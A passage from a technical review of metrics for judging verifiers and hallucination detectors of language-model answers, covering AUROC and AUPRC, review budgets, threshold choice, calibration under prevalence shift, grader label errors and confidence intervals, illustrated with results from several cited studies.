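Richardson and colleagues defend AUROC more directly. In their simulations, AUROC stayed constant when they varied the imbalance but kept the score distributions fixed. They also note that adding many easy negatives raises AUROC, because every new pair is simple to order, but leaves AUPRC unchanged. If the six answers gained ten obviously right ones, all with scores near zero, the first verifier's AUROC would rise from 0.78 to 0.95, while its average precision would stay at 0.81. A benchmark padded with questions that the target model answers easily could therefore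 inflate a verifier's AUROC. For tasks where only the top of the ranking matters, they suggest using the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 0.1. This measure separated Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers and does not depend on prevalence.

Later papers still disagree about whether AUROC is misleading. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling it so, while *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it potentially deceptive under severe imbalance. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on methods for finding missing connections in networks, recommends AUPRC after finding that the two measures often rank methods differently on imbalanced data, but that difference alone can't show which ranking is better. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects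 AUROC because its task requires a limit on the share of false detections. It also rejects AUPRC, because AUPRC measures precision at fixed recall and the task requires measuring recall at a fixed precision.

How the scores will be used seems a better reason for reporting AUPRC than class imbalance is, as HIVE's results show. The usual warning is that AUROC looks high and AUPRC looks low when positives are rare. In HIVE's benchmarks most answers are positives, so AUPRC looks better than AUROC. Zhao and colleagues emphasise both measures on NQOpenLike because of its imbalance, and there the measures rank two other methods differently. On Dream's answers, a probe based on CCS has an AUROC of 81.31 and an AUPRC of 92.98, while TraceDet, a detector that follows the denoising steps, has 79.47 and 94.86. Both methods are scored on the same answers, with the same prevalence, so their curves must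 cross. TraceDet probably places fewer right answers among the most suspect, and the CCS probe orders the rest better.

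## Which verifier is better once a threshold or review budget is fixed?

A team that can check only one answer in 20 needs the verifier that puts the most wrong answers into that 5%, which is not always the one with the highest AUROC. Gulati and Wunder compared a judge's score with a probe at the same review budget, meaning the share of answers that a person can check or a model can recompute.

### Two scores from one judging pass

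Both scores come from the same pass, in which one of three open models judges its own solution to a GSM8K or MATH problem. The judge's score is the probability of "yes". The probe uses the outputs of the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Gulati and Wunder recorded every head's output at the last position of the prompt, just before the verdict. They kept the 32 heads that best separated right from wrong solutions in the training data and trained a small network on their outputs, averaging the results of five random starts.

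With a 5% review budget, each method flags the 5% of answers it rates least likely to be correct. Gemma 3 12B got 80 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems wrong, and each method flagged 66 answers. The probe caught 39 of the errors (recall 0.487) and the judge caught 21 (recall 0.263), even though their AUROCs were close, at 0.879 and 0.848.

Users receive the answers that nobody reviewed, so the error rate among those matters too. Gulati and Wunder call it residual risk. With prevalence $\pi$, error recall $R$ and budget $b$,

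$$\text{residual risk} = \pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}.$$

Residual risk is the share of unreviewed answers that are wrong, $\pi(1-R)/(1-b)$. For Gemma, the probe leaves 41 errors among 1,253 unreviewed answers (3.27%) and the judge leaves 59 (4.71%), a difference of 1.44 percentage points. On the same answers and at a fixed review budget, residual risk depends only on recall, so a paper that reports gains in both has one piece of evidence.

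The next table gives recall in all six settings when 5% of answers are reviewed. The highest possible recall is that of a perfect ranking, in which every reviewed answer is wrong.

| Model and benchmark | Wrong answers | Highest possible recall | Judge's score | Probe | Fewer errors among unreviewed answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.825 | 0.263 | 0.487 | 1.44 |
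| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.617 | 0.308 | 0.402 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.279 | 0.120 | 0.227 | 2.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.272 | 0.200 | 0.254 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.170 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.101 | 1.08 |

The probe finds more errors in every setting, and all six confidence intervals exclude zero. But the gains in recall are hard to compare across rows. Llama's gain on MATH is only 0.021, but at least 222 of the 223 answers the probe flagged were wrong, so almost no further gain was possible at this budget. Even so, 47% of the unreviewed answers were wrong, because Llama gets about half of the MATH answers wrong and the budget covers only 5% of them. On GSM8K, Llama's gain in recall is less than half of Gemma's but lowers residual risk more, because Llama makes about three times as many errors.

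### Why AUROC can miss the difference

The second identity relates AUROC to recall. Suppose someone sets the budget by picking an answer at random and reviewing everything at least as suspect as that one. The chance that a given wrong answer gets reviewed is then its average over all budgets from 0 to 100%. With probability $\pi$ the picked answer is also wrong, and the given answer is equally likely to rank above or below it. With probability $1-\pi$ the picked answer is right, and the wrong answer ranks above it with a probability equal to AUROC. Therefore, in a large set of answers,

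$$\text{average recall over all budgets} = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}.$$

For Gemma on GSM8K, this gives 0.856 for the probe and 0.827 for the judge. The probe leads by 0.029 on average across all budgets but by 0.225 at a 5% budget, so most of its advantage must come from small budgets. At a 20% budget, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. A team that planned to review half of all answers would have little reason to build the probe.

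Qwen2.5 on GSM8K is the clearest case where the metrics rank the verifiers differently. The judge has a higher AUROC, though the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The probe has a higher average precision for errors (0.538 against 0.419), and when 5% of answers are reviewed, it finds 43 of the 107 errors while the judge finds 33. By the identity, the judge must find more errors than the probe at some larger budgets, but few teams would review that many answers.

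The comparison isn't quite fair to the judge, because each probe was trained on roughly 7,000 labelled solutions and the judge's score needs no labels. Gulati and Wunder also trained a detector on seven surface features of the solution, such as its length and number of digits. On Llama's MATH answers, this detector had an AUROC of 0.780, well above the judge's 0.696. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from having labels, and a classifier trained on both the judge's score and these features would be a stronger baseline. But the probe does more than measure length. When Gulati and Wunder subtracted whatever a linear model could predict from the seven features, the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.012 to 0.035.

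### Spending the budget on more computation

A system can solve problems with suspect answers again instead of sending those answers to a person. Gulati and Wunder tried this on GSM8K by drawing five new solutions for each selected problem and taking the majority answer. Voting on every problem raised Llama's accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%, correcting 120 wrong answers but changing 28 right answers to wrong ones. Gemma's accuracy rose from 94.2% to 95.1%, with 19 answers corrected and 7 made wrong. Since extra solutions help even when the system picks problems at random, using a score to pick them is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy more than random selection does with the same number of extra solutions.

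With 10% of problems selected for a new vote, the probe beat random selection by 2.20 points for Llama and 0.89 for Gemma. It beat the judge's score by 1.22 points for Llama and tied it exactly for Gemma. The probe was much better than the judge at finding Gemma's errors, but finding an error helps here only if a new vote would correct it, which was true of only 19 of Gemma's errors. An ideal score for this purpose would predict how a new vote would change correctness, rather than whether the current answer is wrong.

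Selection still saved a lot of computation. With either score, Gemma reached about 95.1%, the same as voting on every problem, while generating 1.5 solutions per problem instead of 6. These results cover two models, one benchmark and a single set of sampled solutions.

### A probe moved to another benchmark

The probe's advantage mostly disappeared when Gulati and Wunder trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other. All figures are AUROCs.

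| Model and test benchmark | Probe trained on the same benchmark | Probe trained on the other | Judge's score | Surface features trained on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.738 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.822 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.873 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.848 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
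| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.696 | 0.771 |

The probe lost between 0.040 and 0.270 in all six directions, and the judge's score beat the transferred probe in all but Llama on GSM8K, where the judge is weak. Surface features lost at most 0.030, but they started lower and usually stayed below the judge.

The models ran with 16-bit weights and a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply on GSM8K, but with 8-bit weights and 4,096 tokens on MATH. Lower precision changes the probe's inputs, and longer replies change the text those inputs come from, so the experiment can't show whether the dataset, the precision or the reply length made the probe perform worse. HIVE kept its lead on unfamiliar benchmarks, but that lead was over a text-only control trained on the same old benchmark, whereas the judge's score doesn't depend on such training. For a developer without labelled answers from the intended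 setup, the judge's score is the safer choice.

### HIVE's decisions at its chosen threshold

A review budget suits answers that arrive in a batch, but a system that must release or withhold each answer immediately needs a threshold. Zhao and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data and apply it unchanged to the test answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$.

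This measure is very forgiving when most answers are wrong. Flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

Flagging every one of Dream's HotpotQA answers as wrong gives an F1 score of 0.873, because 77.5% of them are wrong. The table compares this baseline with several of the detectors. All figures in the table are percentages, and specificity is the share of right answers that a method leaves unflagged.

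| Method | Dream: F1 | Balanced accuracy | Specificity | LLaDA: F1 | Balanced accuracy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 87.3 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Perplexity | 87.19 | 50.47 | 1.42 | 85.99 | 50.02 | 0.07 |
| CCS | 90.53 | 73.72 | 53.54 | 90.30 | 74.13 | 53.45 |
| TraceDet | 89.78 | 76.48 | 62.68 | 86.23 | 51.04 | 2.10 |
| HIVE | 91.47 | 77.77 | 61.96 | 91.20 | 79.39 | 65.53 |

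Perplexity reaches an F1 of 87.19 by flagging nearly every answer. HIVE scores only four points higher on F1 but 27 points higher on balanced accuracy. Its threshold is still strict, flagging 38% of the correct answers.

On LLaDA, TraceDet's AUROC of 86.05 is close to CCS's 87.79, yet TraceDet flags almost every answer, while CCS leaves half of the correct ones unflagged. A better threshold for TraceDet very probably existed. The threshold chosen on the validation data may not have suited the test scores, in which case TraceDet's 2.10 is due more to the threshold than to the detector.

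Zhao and colleagues report these measures for the text-only control on just one set of answers, Dream's on TriviaQA. On that set, HIVE flags 88.7% of the wrong answers and 21.5% of the right ones, while the control flags 81.9% and 25.4%. Over 13,973 answers, HIVE releases about 580 fewer wrong answers and flags about 210 fewer right ones. These counts are approximate because the control's printed F1 doesn't quite match its other figures. HIVE makes fewer errors of both kinds, so at these thresholds it is the better choice however the two kinds are weighted.

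### Four ways to choose a threshold

When one verifier misses fewer errors and another raises fewer false alarms, the choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Every threshold rule implies a relative weight for the two, even if nobody has stated it.

When the threshold is chosen to maximize F1, the relative weight of misses and false alarms depends on the verifier's own performance. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that if scores are calibrated probabilities of error, F1 is highest when the verifier flags every answer that scores at least half of the best achievable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 0.5. A useless verifier that gave every HotpotQA answer a score of 0.775 would have a threshold of about 0.44 and flag them all. The threshold also depends on the other answers in the batch. An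 answer with a 0.1 chance of being wrong is flagged if it is the most suspect answer in the batch, but not if many others have a 0.5 chance.

Youden's index is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so maximising it also maximises balanced accuracy. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed that the relative costs this implies for false alarms and missed errors depend on prevalence, here the share of wrong answers, $\pi$. With calibrated scores, the rule flags answers whose score is at least $\pi$. When 77.5% of answers are wrong, one false alarm counts as much as 3.4 missed errors. At 6%, one missed error counts as much as 16 false alarms. An improvement in the target model seems a poor reason to reverse priorities in this way.

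A cost-based threshold starts from the priorities. If a missed error costs $C_M$ and a false alarm $C_F$, flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of releasing the answer, $sC_M$, is at least the expected cost of flagging it, $(1-s)C_F$. That gives

$$s \ge \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.10 at any prevalence, provided that the score is a calibrated probability for the answers being judged. Without calibration, a developer can try each threshold on labelled answers and keep the one with the fewest errors, counting each miss as nine false alarms. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* describes an equivalent rule, which is to maximise a generalised Youden index. This index weights specificity by how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss and by $(1-\pi)/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the prevalence.

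A developer can also fix the false positive rate, for instance by setting the threshold so that 5% of right answers score above it. This requires a sample of right answers, but the developer doesn't need calibrated scores or an estimate of how bad each kind of error is.

The table shows how far the rules differ for an imaginary verifier. Before calibration, its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for wrong answers and one for right answers, with means two standard deviations apart. Its AUROC is 0.92, about the same as HIVE's on Dream's TriviaQA answers. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

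| Rule | 77.5% of answers wrong | 6% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 0.95, 0.38 | 0.55, 0.03 |
| Youden's index | 0.84, 0.16 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| A miss costs nine false alarms | 0.997, 0.76 | 0.77, 0.10 |
| False positive rate of 5% | 0.64, 0.05 | 0.64, 0.05 |

Two verifiers tested under different rules can thus look very different even if they rank answers equally well.

A fixed false positive rate makes most sense when errors are rare, because false alarms then take up most of the reviewers' time. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well language models detect hallucinated references in scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of them and wrongly flagged 5.0% of valid references, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% and wrongly flagged 70.2%. DeepSeek has the higher F1 on the benchmark, 0.727 against 0.627, but 54% of the benchmark's references are hallucinated.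 Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for a conference, which would mean 20 bad references in every 1,000. Gemini would flag about 59 references, 10 of them bad, and DeepSeek about 706, 18 of them bad. Gemini's F1 would then be about 0.24 and DeepSeek's about 0.05. A venue might still reject both if it could not tolerate missing half of the bad references.

### When ranking is enough and when calibration matters

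With a fixed review budget, a verifier only has to rank answers, so a badly calibrated one can still be the best choice. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes its hidden-state score as a ranking signal, not a calibrated probability. A cut-off at zero on that score catches 56.9% of wrong answers and flags 29.7% of right ones, but a score of zero doesn't correspond to any particular probability that an answer is wrong.

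Calibration matters when a score is used as a probability. A developer needs calibrated scores to apply the cost formula directly, to show users a probability, or to estimate how many errors remain in a batch. Calibration also matters when one queue mixes answers scored by several verifiers, since a 0.8 from one may correspond to the same probability as a 0.5 from another.

### When the share of wrong answers changes

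Calibration doesn't survive a change in prevalence. If wrong answers still produce the same range of scores as before, and right answers do too, a change in their proportions leaves AUROC and the false positive rate alone but makes every stated probability wrong. The correction multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

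If a verifier is calibrated on answers of which 77.5% are wrong, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.14 when corrected for a set in which only 6% are wrong. This correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so it isn't needed when a review budget is fixed. The threshold that gives the best F1 does depend on the share of wrong answers. If the imaginary verifier kept its best-F1 threshold from the 77.5% set, it would flag 41 of every 100 answers in the 6% set, and fewer than 6 of those 41 would be wrong. Its F1 would be 0.24 instead of the achievable 0.54.

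Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, found the same pattern in medical images. Across 30 classification tasks, calibration error grew as class proportions moved away from those in development. In the 24 tasks with two classes, tuned thresholds also stopped being optimal. Recalibrating with an estimate of the new prevalence, without new labelled images, cut the expected cost of the decisions by 25% on average.

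Shifts this large do occur with language models. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, found a 37-fold difference in hallucination rates across three domains, though only for four small models. Error rates can differ even between a benchmark's official training and test sets. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, Llama got 31% of the MATH training problems wrong but 49% of the test problems, excluding unfinished solutions. Gulati and Wunder first matched the two methods' precision on the training data, but switched to fixed budgets because the match might not hold on the test set.

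Smaller shifts may do little harm. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), a threshold chosen on development data to accept 80% of cases stayed close to its original operating point after a moderate shift. The change was much smaller than the difference in error rate between the two systems tested.

The odds correction also fails if the answers themselves change. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on references to papers newer than its training data, the share of valid references it flagged rose from 41% to 76%. Estimating prevalence would not have detected this rise, and a threshold meant to hold false positives at 5% could fail in the same way. Detecting such a failure requires a new sample of labelled answers from the system in use.

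## When is a reported difference between verifiers trustworthy?

HIVE's AUROC is on average 3.15 points higher than that of its text-only control. Better evidence could explain a difference of that size, but so could label errors, a small test set or a lucky training run.

### A grader built on the same model

HIVE's grader and verifier both start from the same Qwen model, so the grader's labels should be checked against human judgment. Zhao and colleagues had two people judge 120 test answers without seeing the grader's decisions. The sample had 20 answers from each combination of target model and benchmark, half labelled right and half labelled wrong. The two people agreed with each other on 94.2% of the answers. After they settled their disagreements, the grader's labels matched theirs on 111 of the 120 answers (92.5%).

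All nine mistakes seem to fall under the same label. Zhao and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 92.46%, and with 60 answers under each label, nine mistakes give that figure only if they all have the same label. So about 15% of the answers under one label were mislabelled, though the published figures don't show which label it was. For LLaDA on NQOpenLike, where 83% of answers are labelled "wrong", mistakes under "wrong" would affect about 12% of all labels, and mistakes under "right" less than 3%. Mistakes under "wrong" are more likely, since the grader is instructed to choose "wrong" when unsure.

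What label mistakes do to a comparison depends on whether they are related to the verifiers' scores. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right, and $\beta$ the share labelled right that are really wrong. If the mistakes are random with respect to the score, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

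This happens because a mislabelled answer often turns a pair into two right answers or two wrong ones, which any verifier orders "correctly" half the time. In the audit, $\alpha + \beta$ is about 0.15, whichever label the mistakes fall under. Random mistakes at that rate would shrink every lead by 15% without changing the order of the verifiers.

They would also limit a perfect verifier to an AUROC of 0.925, and HIVE scores 0.924 on Dream's TriviaQA answers. To reach that score with random label mistakes, HIVE would have to order 99.8% of pairs correctly, which is hard to believe. The labels in that setting may be more accurate than average. The audit covers only 20 answers there, and even the overall figure of 15% could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%. Alternatively, HIVE may reproduce some of the grader's mistakes, which the test then counts as successes.

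Training on the grader's labels makes such shared mistakes likely, and using the same model as grader and verifier can also cause them. When the grader ignores a reference answer that conflicts with what Qwen has learned, a Qwen verifier may have learned the same falsehood and match the wrong label. The text-only control has the same advantage, so much of the bias should cancel when HIVE is compared with it. The bias doesn't cancel when HIVE is compared with semantic entropy, which isn't trained on the labels. Some bias could remain even in the comparison with the control if hidden states help predict the grader's mistakes in addition to Dream's.

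Answer length is a common source of shared mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes how, when a grader wrongly rejects long answers, a detector that marks long answers as likely wrong gets credit for agreeing with those errors. The paper also calls AUROC unbiased when label errors are independent of the score, which overlooks the shrinkage described above. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) avoids the length problem by grading on an exact match to a final number or option letter. Even then, length can matter if the grader counts unreadable replies as wrong and long replies are more often unreadable.

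Researchers can check for bias in the original labels by having people or an unrelated model relabel the test answers, then reporting the difference between the verifiers under both sets of labels. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but leave this check to future work.

### What happens when the grader changes

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports such a comparison for six detectors that need no labelled training data. One set of labels counted an answer as correct if it had a high enough ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words the answer shares with the reference. GPT-4o-mini produced the other set by comparing the answer's meaning with the reference's. The table gives AUROC for Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real search questions.

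| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity falls from third to fifth. Perplexity's score drops by 31% of its old value. The paper gives the loss as 45.9% because it divides the drop by the new, lower score.

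Word overlap didn't inflate every result. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, the score for length-normalised entropy rose from 0.521 to 0.605 when GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. Length is again the most likely cause of the distortion. A correct answer in a long sentence shares few of its words with a short reference, so ROUGE-L marks it wrong, which favours any detector that responds to length. Simple length measures rivalled the more complex detectors. When the prompt included five example answers, which probably made the replies more like the references, eRank's average loss on Llama shrank from 16.7% to 4.2%.

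Three people also judged 200 of the Mistral answers. GPT-4o-mini's agreement score with them was 0.72, and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither score represents agreement on ordinary answers. GPT-4o-mini's labels were better than ROUGE-L's, but their precision was only 0.74, so they are still far from a gold standard.

A poor grader can hide differences between verifiers as well as create them. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using correctness labels based on word overlap. The detectors' AUROCs were between 0.46 and 0.59, though the same detectors had scored 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. The grader had marked about 60% of the answers correct, while published results for models of this size are below 30%. Comparing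 a grader's pass rate with published results is easy, and here it exposed a serious fault. But the detectors may also have contributed to the low AUROCs, since three of them measure disagreement between samples and so miss misconceptions that the model repeats.

### Scores that come from the text

Correct labels don't help if the wording of the test items gives them away. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) evaluated 22 detection methods on six datasets, using up to 12 open models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of these, HaluEval, the paper's baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 by comparing only the words of the two answers, without running a language model.

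They then checked results above 0.85 in three ways. They resampled the test answers 1,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval, shuffled the test labels 30 times to see whether AUROC fell to 0.5, and measured the lead over the text baseline. A result passed if the interval stayed above 0.80 and the lead was more than 0.05. Of the eight results in their verification table, three passed, two were "partial" and three were "artifacts".

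Three out of eight can't be taken as the share of results across the field that would hold up, because the table omits some other high scores from the main results, and a few figures differ between the two. All three results that held up come from HaluBench, where the prompt doesn't contain the paired answers. One is from a method that the paper elsewhere describes as requiring such pairs, and another is from an ensemble that includes this method. That leaves DRIFT, a probe on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers, with an AUROC of 0.915 against 0.77 for the text baseline. DRIFT also provides the clearest evidence of the shortcut, since it scored 0.96 on HaluEval in its usual format but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions.

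Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffle only the test labels, without retraining the probe. This is a weak check because any set of scores has an average AUROC of 0.5 against shuffled labels. Retraining on shuffled labels can reveal more. Kirin (2026) did this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* with probes that pick the best of several candidate answers. The probes trained on shuffled labels chose correctly 33% to 42% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Kirin couldn't find the reason, so the paper compares each real probe with the version of it trained on shuffled labels instead of with chance.

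A verifier that beats a simple word comparison may still be relying on subtler clues in the text. A text-only control like HIVE's is a harder test, because it learns from the same labels. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also uses a trained text baseline, and it gives an interval for the difference in AUROC. For the smaller of its two models, the probe's AUROC was 0.814 and the baseline's was 0.778, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.032 to 0.039.

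### How much a test set can resolve

AUROC is estimated from a limited number of answers, and its precision is limited most by the number in the rarer class. Mittal and Mittal tested two small models on 200 TriviaQA questions each. Llama-3.2-3B got 12 right and Qwen2.5-3B got 5. With so few correct answers, the 95% intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide.

On Llama, a word-overlap detector came first with 0.836 and semantic entropy last with 0.691. On Qwen, semantic entropy came first with 0.892. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking reverses between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But with only four detectors, two random orders would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. The intervals also overlap within each model, so the data can't establish a ranking for either model or show that it reversed.

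HIVE's tests are much larger. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error of an AUROC, $A$, from the numbers of wrong and right answers, $n_W$ and $n_R$:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_W - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_R - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_W\, n_R}.$$

Here $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ approximates the chance that two random wrong answers both score above one right answer, and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ the chance that one wrong answer scores above two right ones. If LLaDA's NQOpenLike test set has the same error rate as the whole dataset, about 1,451 of its 1,752 answers are wrong and 301 are right. The standard error is then 0.0095 for HIVE's AUROC of 0.857 and 0.0113 for the control's 0.811. If the two estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0095^2 + 0.0113^2} \approx 0.015$. The table repeats this calculation for every setting, in points of AUROC.

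| Target model and benchmark | HIVE's gain | Standard error | Gain divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, HotpotQA | 2.34 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| Dream, NQOpenLike | 2.13 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 3.82 | 0.4 | 10.9 |
| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 1.73 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| LLaDA, NQOpenLike | 4.60 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 4.26 | 0.4 | 11.1 |

A ratio of about 2 corresponds to a 95% interval that just excludes zero. Only Dream on NQOpenLike has a ratio below that. The smallest gain, LLaDA's on HotpotQA, is well above sampling error because that test set has ten times as many answers.

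The estimates are not really independent, though, because both verifiers judge the same answers. A test set that happens to contain many obvious errors raises both AUROCs, and the shared luck drops out of the difference. A paired bootstrap takes this into account:

1. Draw 1,752 answers at random from the test set, with replacement, so that "Leda" might appear twice and "Helen" not at all.
2. Compute both verifiers' AUROCs on this same draw and subtract one from the other.
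3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

If the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.5 across draws, the standard error of the gain for Dream on NQOpenLike would fall from 1.4 points to 1.0, and the confidence interval around the 2.13-point gain would just exclude zero. Zhao and colleagues report no intervals, but anyone with both sets of scores could compute them in minutes.

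When a test set has several answers to each question, the bootstrap should resample whole questions. Kirin does this because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow.

### Variation between training runs

A paired bootstrap keeps both trained verifiers fixed, so it estimates how much the difference between them would vary with other test answers, but not how much it would vary if they were retrained with different random seeds. Zhao and colleagues trained each system once per setting. If AUROC typically varied by one point between runs, the difference between two single runs would vary by about 1.4 points, which is not much less than HIVE's smallest gain.

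Small probes seem to vary less than that. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* gives spreads of 0.5 and 0.8 points for its two main probes, apparently across seeds. A seven-billion-parameter verifier trained with LoRA could vary more than those probes or less. HIVE won in all six settings, each with separate training runs, which is somewhat reassuring. If neither design were better and the settings were independent, HIVE would win all six once in 64 tries. The settings aren't fully independent, because Dream and LLaDA answered the same questions.

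When a probe is quick to train, the bootstrap can include training. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) resamples both the training and test questions and refits the probe each time. This would take far too long for HIVE, but three to five training runs of each verifier would at least give a rough idea of how much its results vary.

Seemingly trivial choices can also affect whether a result counts as significant. In one of Kirin's tests, adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.05. The code hadn't fixed how to divide the questions into groups for cross-validation, so Kirin tried 31 random divisions. The gain stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but its interval excluded zero in only 16.

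### Hard questions or wrong answers?

A detector can have a high AUROC if it only recognises hard questions and doesn't judge the answers. Suppose a target model answers a hard question five times and gets four wrong, and answers an easy one five times and gets one wrong. A detector that gives 0.8 to every answer to the hard question and 0.2 to every answer to the easy one has a pooled AUROC of 0.80. Its AUROC within each question is 0.5, because all the answers to that question get the same score.

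Such a detector is still useful for deciding which answers a person should check, but it can't help choose among several answers to one question. Its success is not evidence that hidden states reveal a particular mistake, and may also depend on the mix of questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training. A probe can do well on that test by detecting mentions of 2025.

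*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that a test with one answer per question can't separate the two abilities, because it only compares answers to different questions. HIVE's tests have this design. The text-only control also receives the question, so clues about difficulty that it could detect from the wording don't explain HIVE's gain. But Dream's hidden states might show that the model has little information about Hermione's family without showing whether the answer "Leda" is wrong.

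Kirin tested this in a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. The model answered each synthetic logic question four times. A probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added six facts about each question, such as the length of the proof it required, to the token-probability baseline. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (interval −0.006 to 0.109).

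So difficulty could explain much of the original lead, but not all of the probe's success. Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%, compared with 52% for the baseline. The signal was strongest where the wrong answer was stated first, which suggests that the probe partly detects when a model reaches a conclusion too early. Detecting this may not require hidden states, since a simple classifier given the same 48 tokens as text scored 75% on these pairs. On grade-school math the probe scored 53%, and the interval included chance.

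Running this test on HIVE would require sampling several answers per question from Dream and LLaDA. Only questions with both right and wrong answers would count, which excludes the easiest and the hardest. A substitute that needs less compute is to train a verifier on the question alone. If adding hidden states to this question-only verifier produced most of HIVE's gain, the gain would come mainly from information about question difficulty.

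### Correctness or belief

Comparing answers to the same question still doesn't show whether a probe detects correctness or the model's belief. A model usually believes its right answers more than its wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness may learn to detect belief. Lu separated correctness from belief by looking at cases where they conflict.

Lu had four language models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, answer questions about math and film actors. For each question, Lu took one right and one wrong answer, asked the model whether it believed each was correct, and kept only answers that the model clearly endorsed or rejected. The important cases are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the answer, before the model saw the request to judge it. The probe was a single direction, the average hidden state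 for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, and Lu computed it without using information about the model's beliefs.

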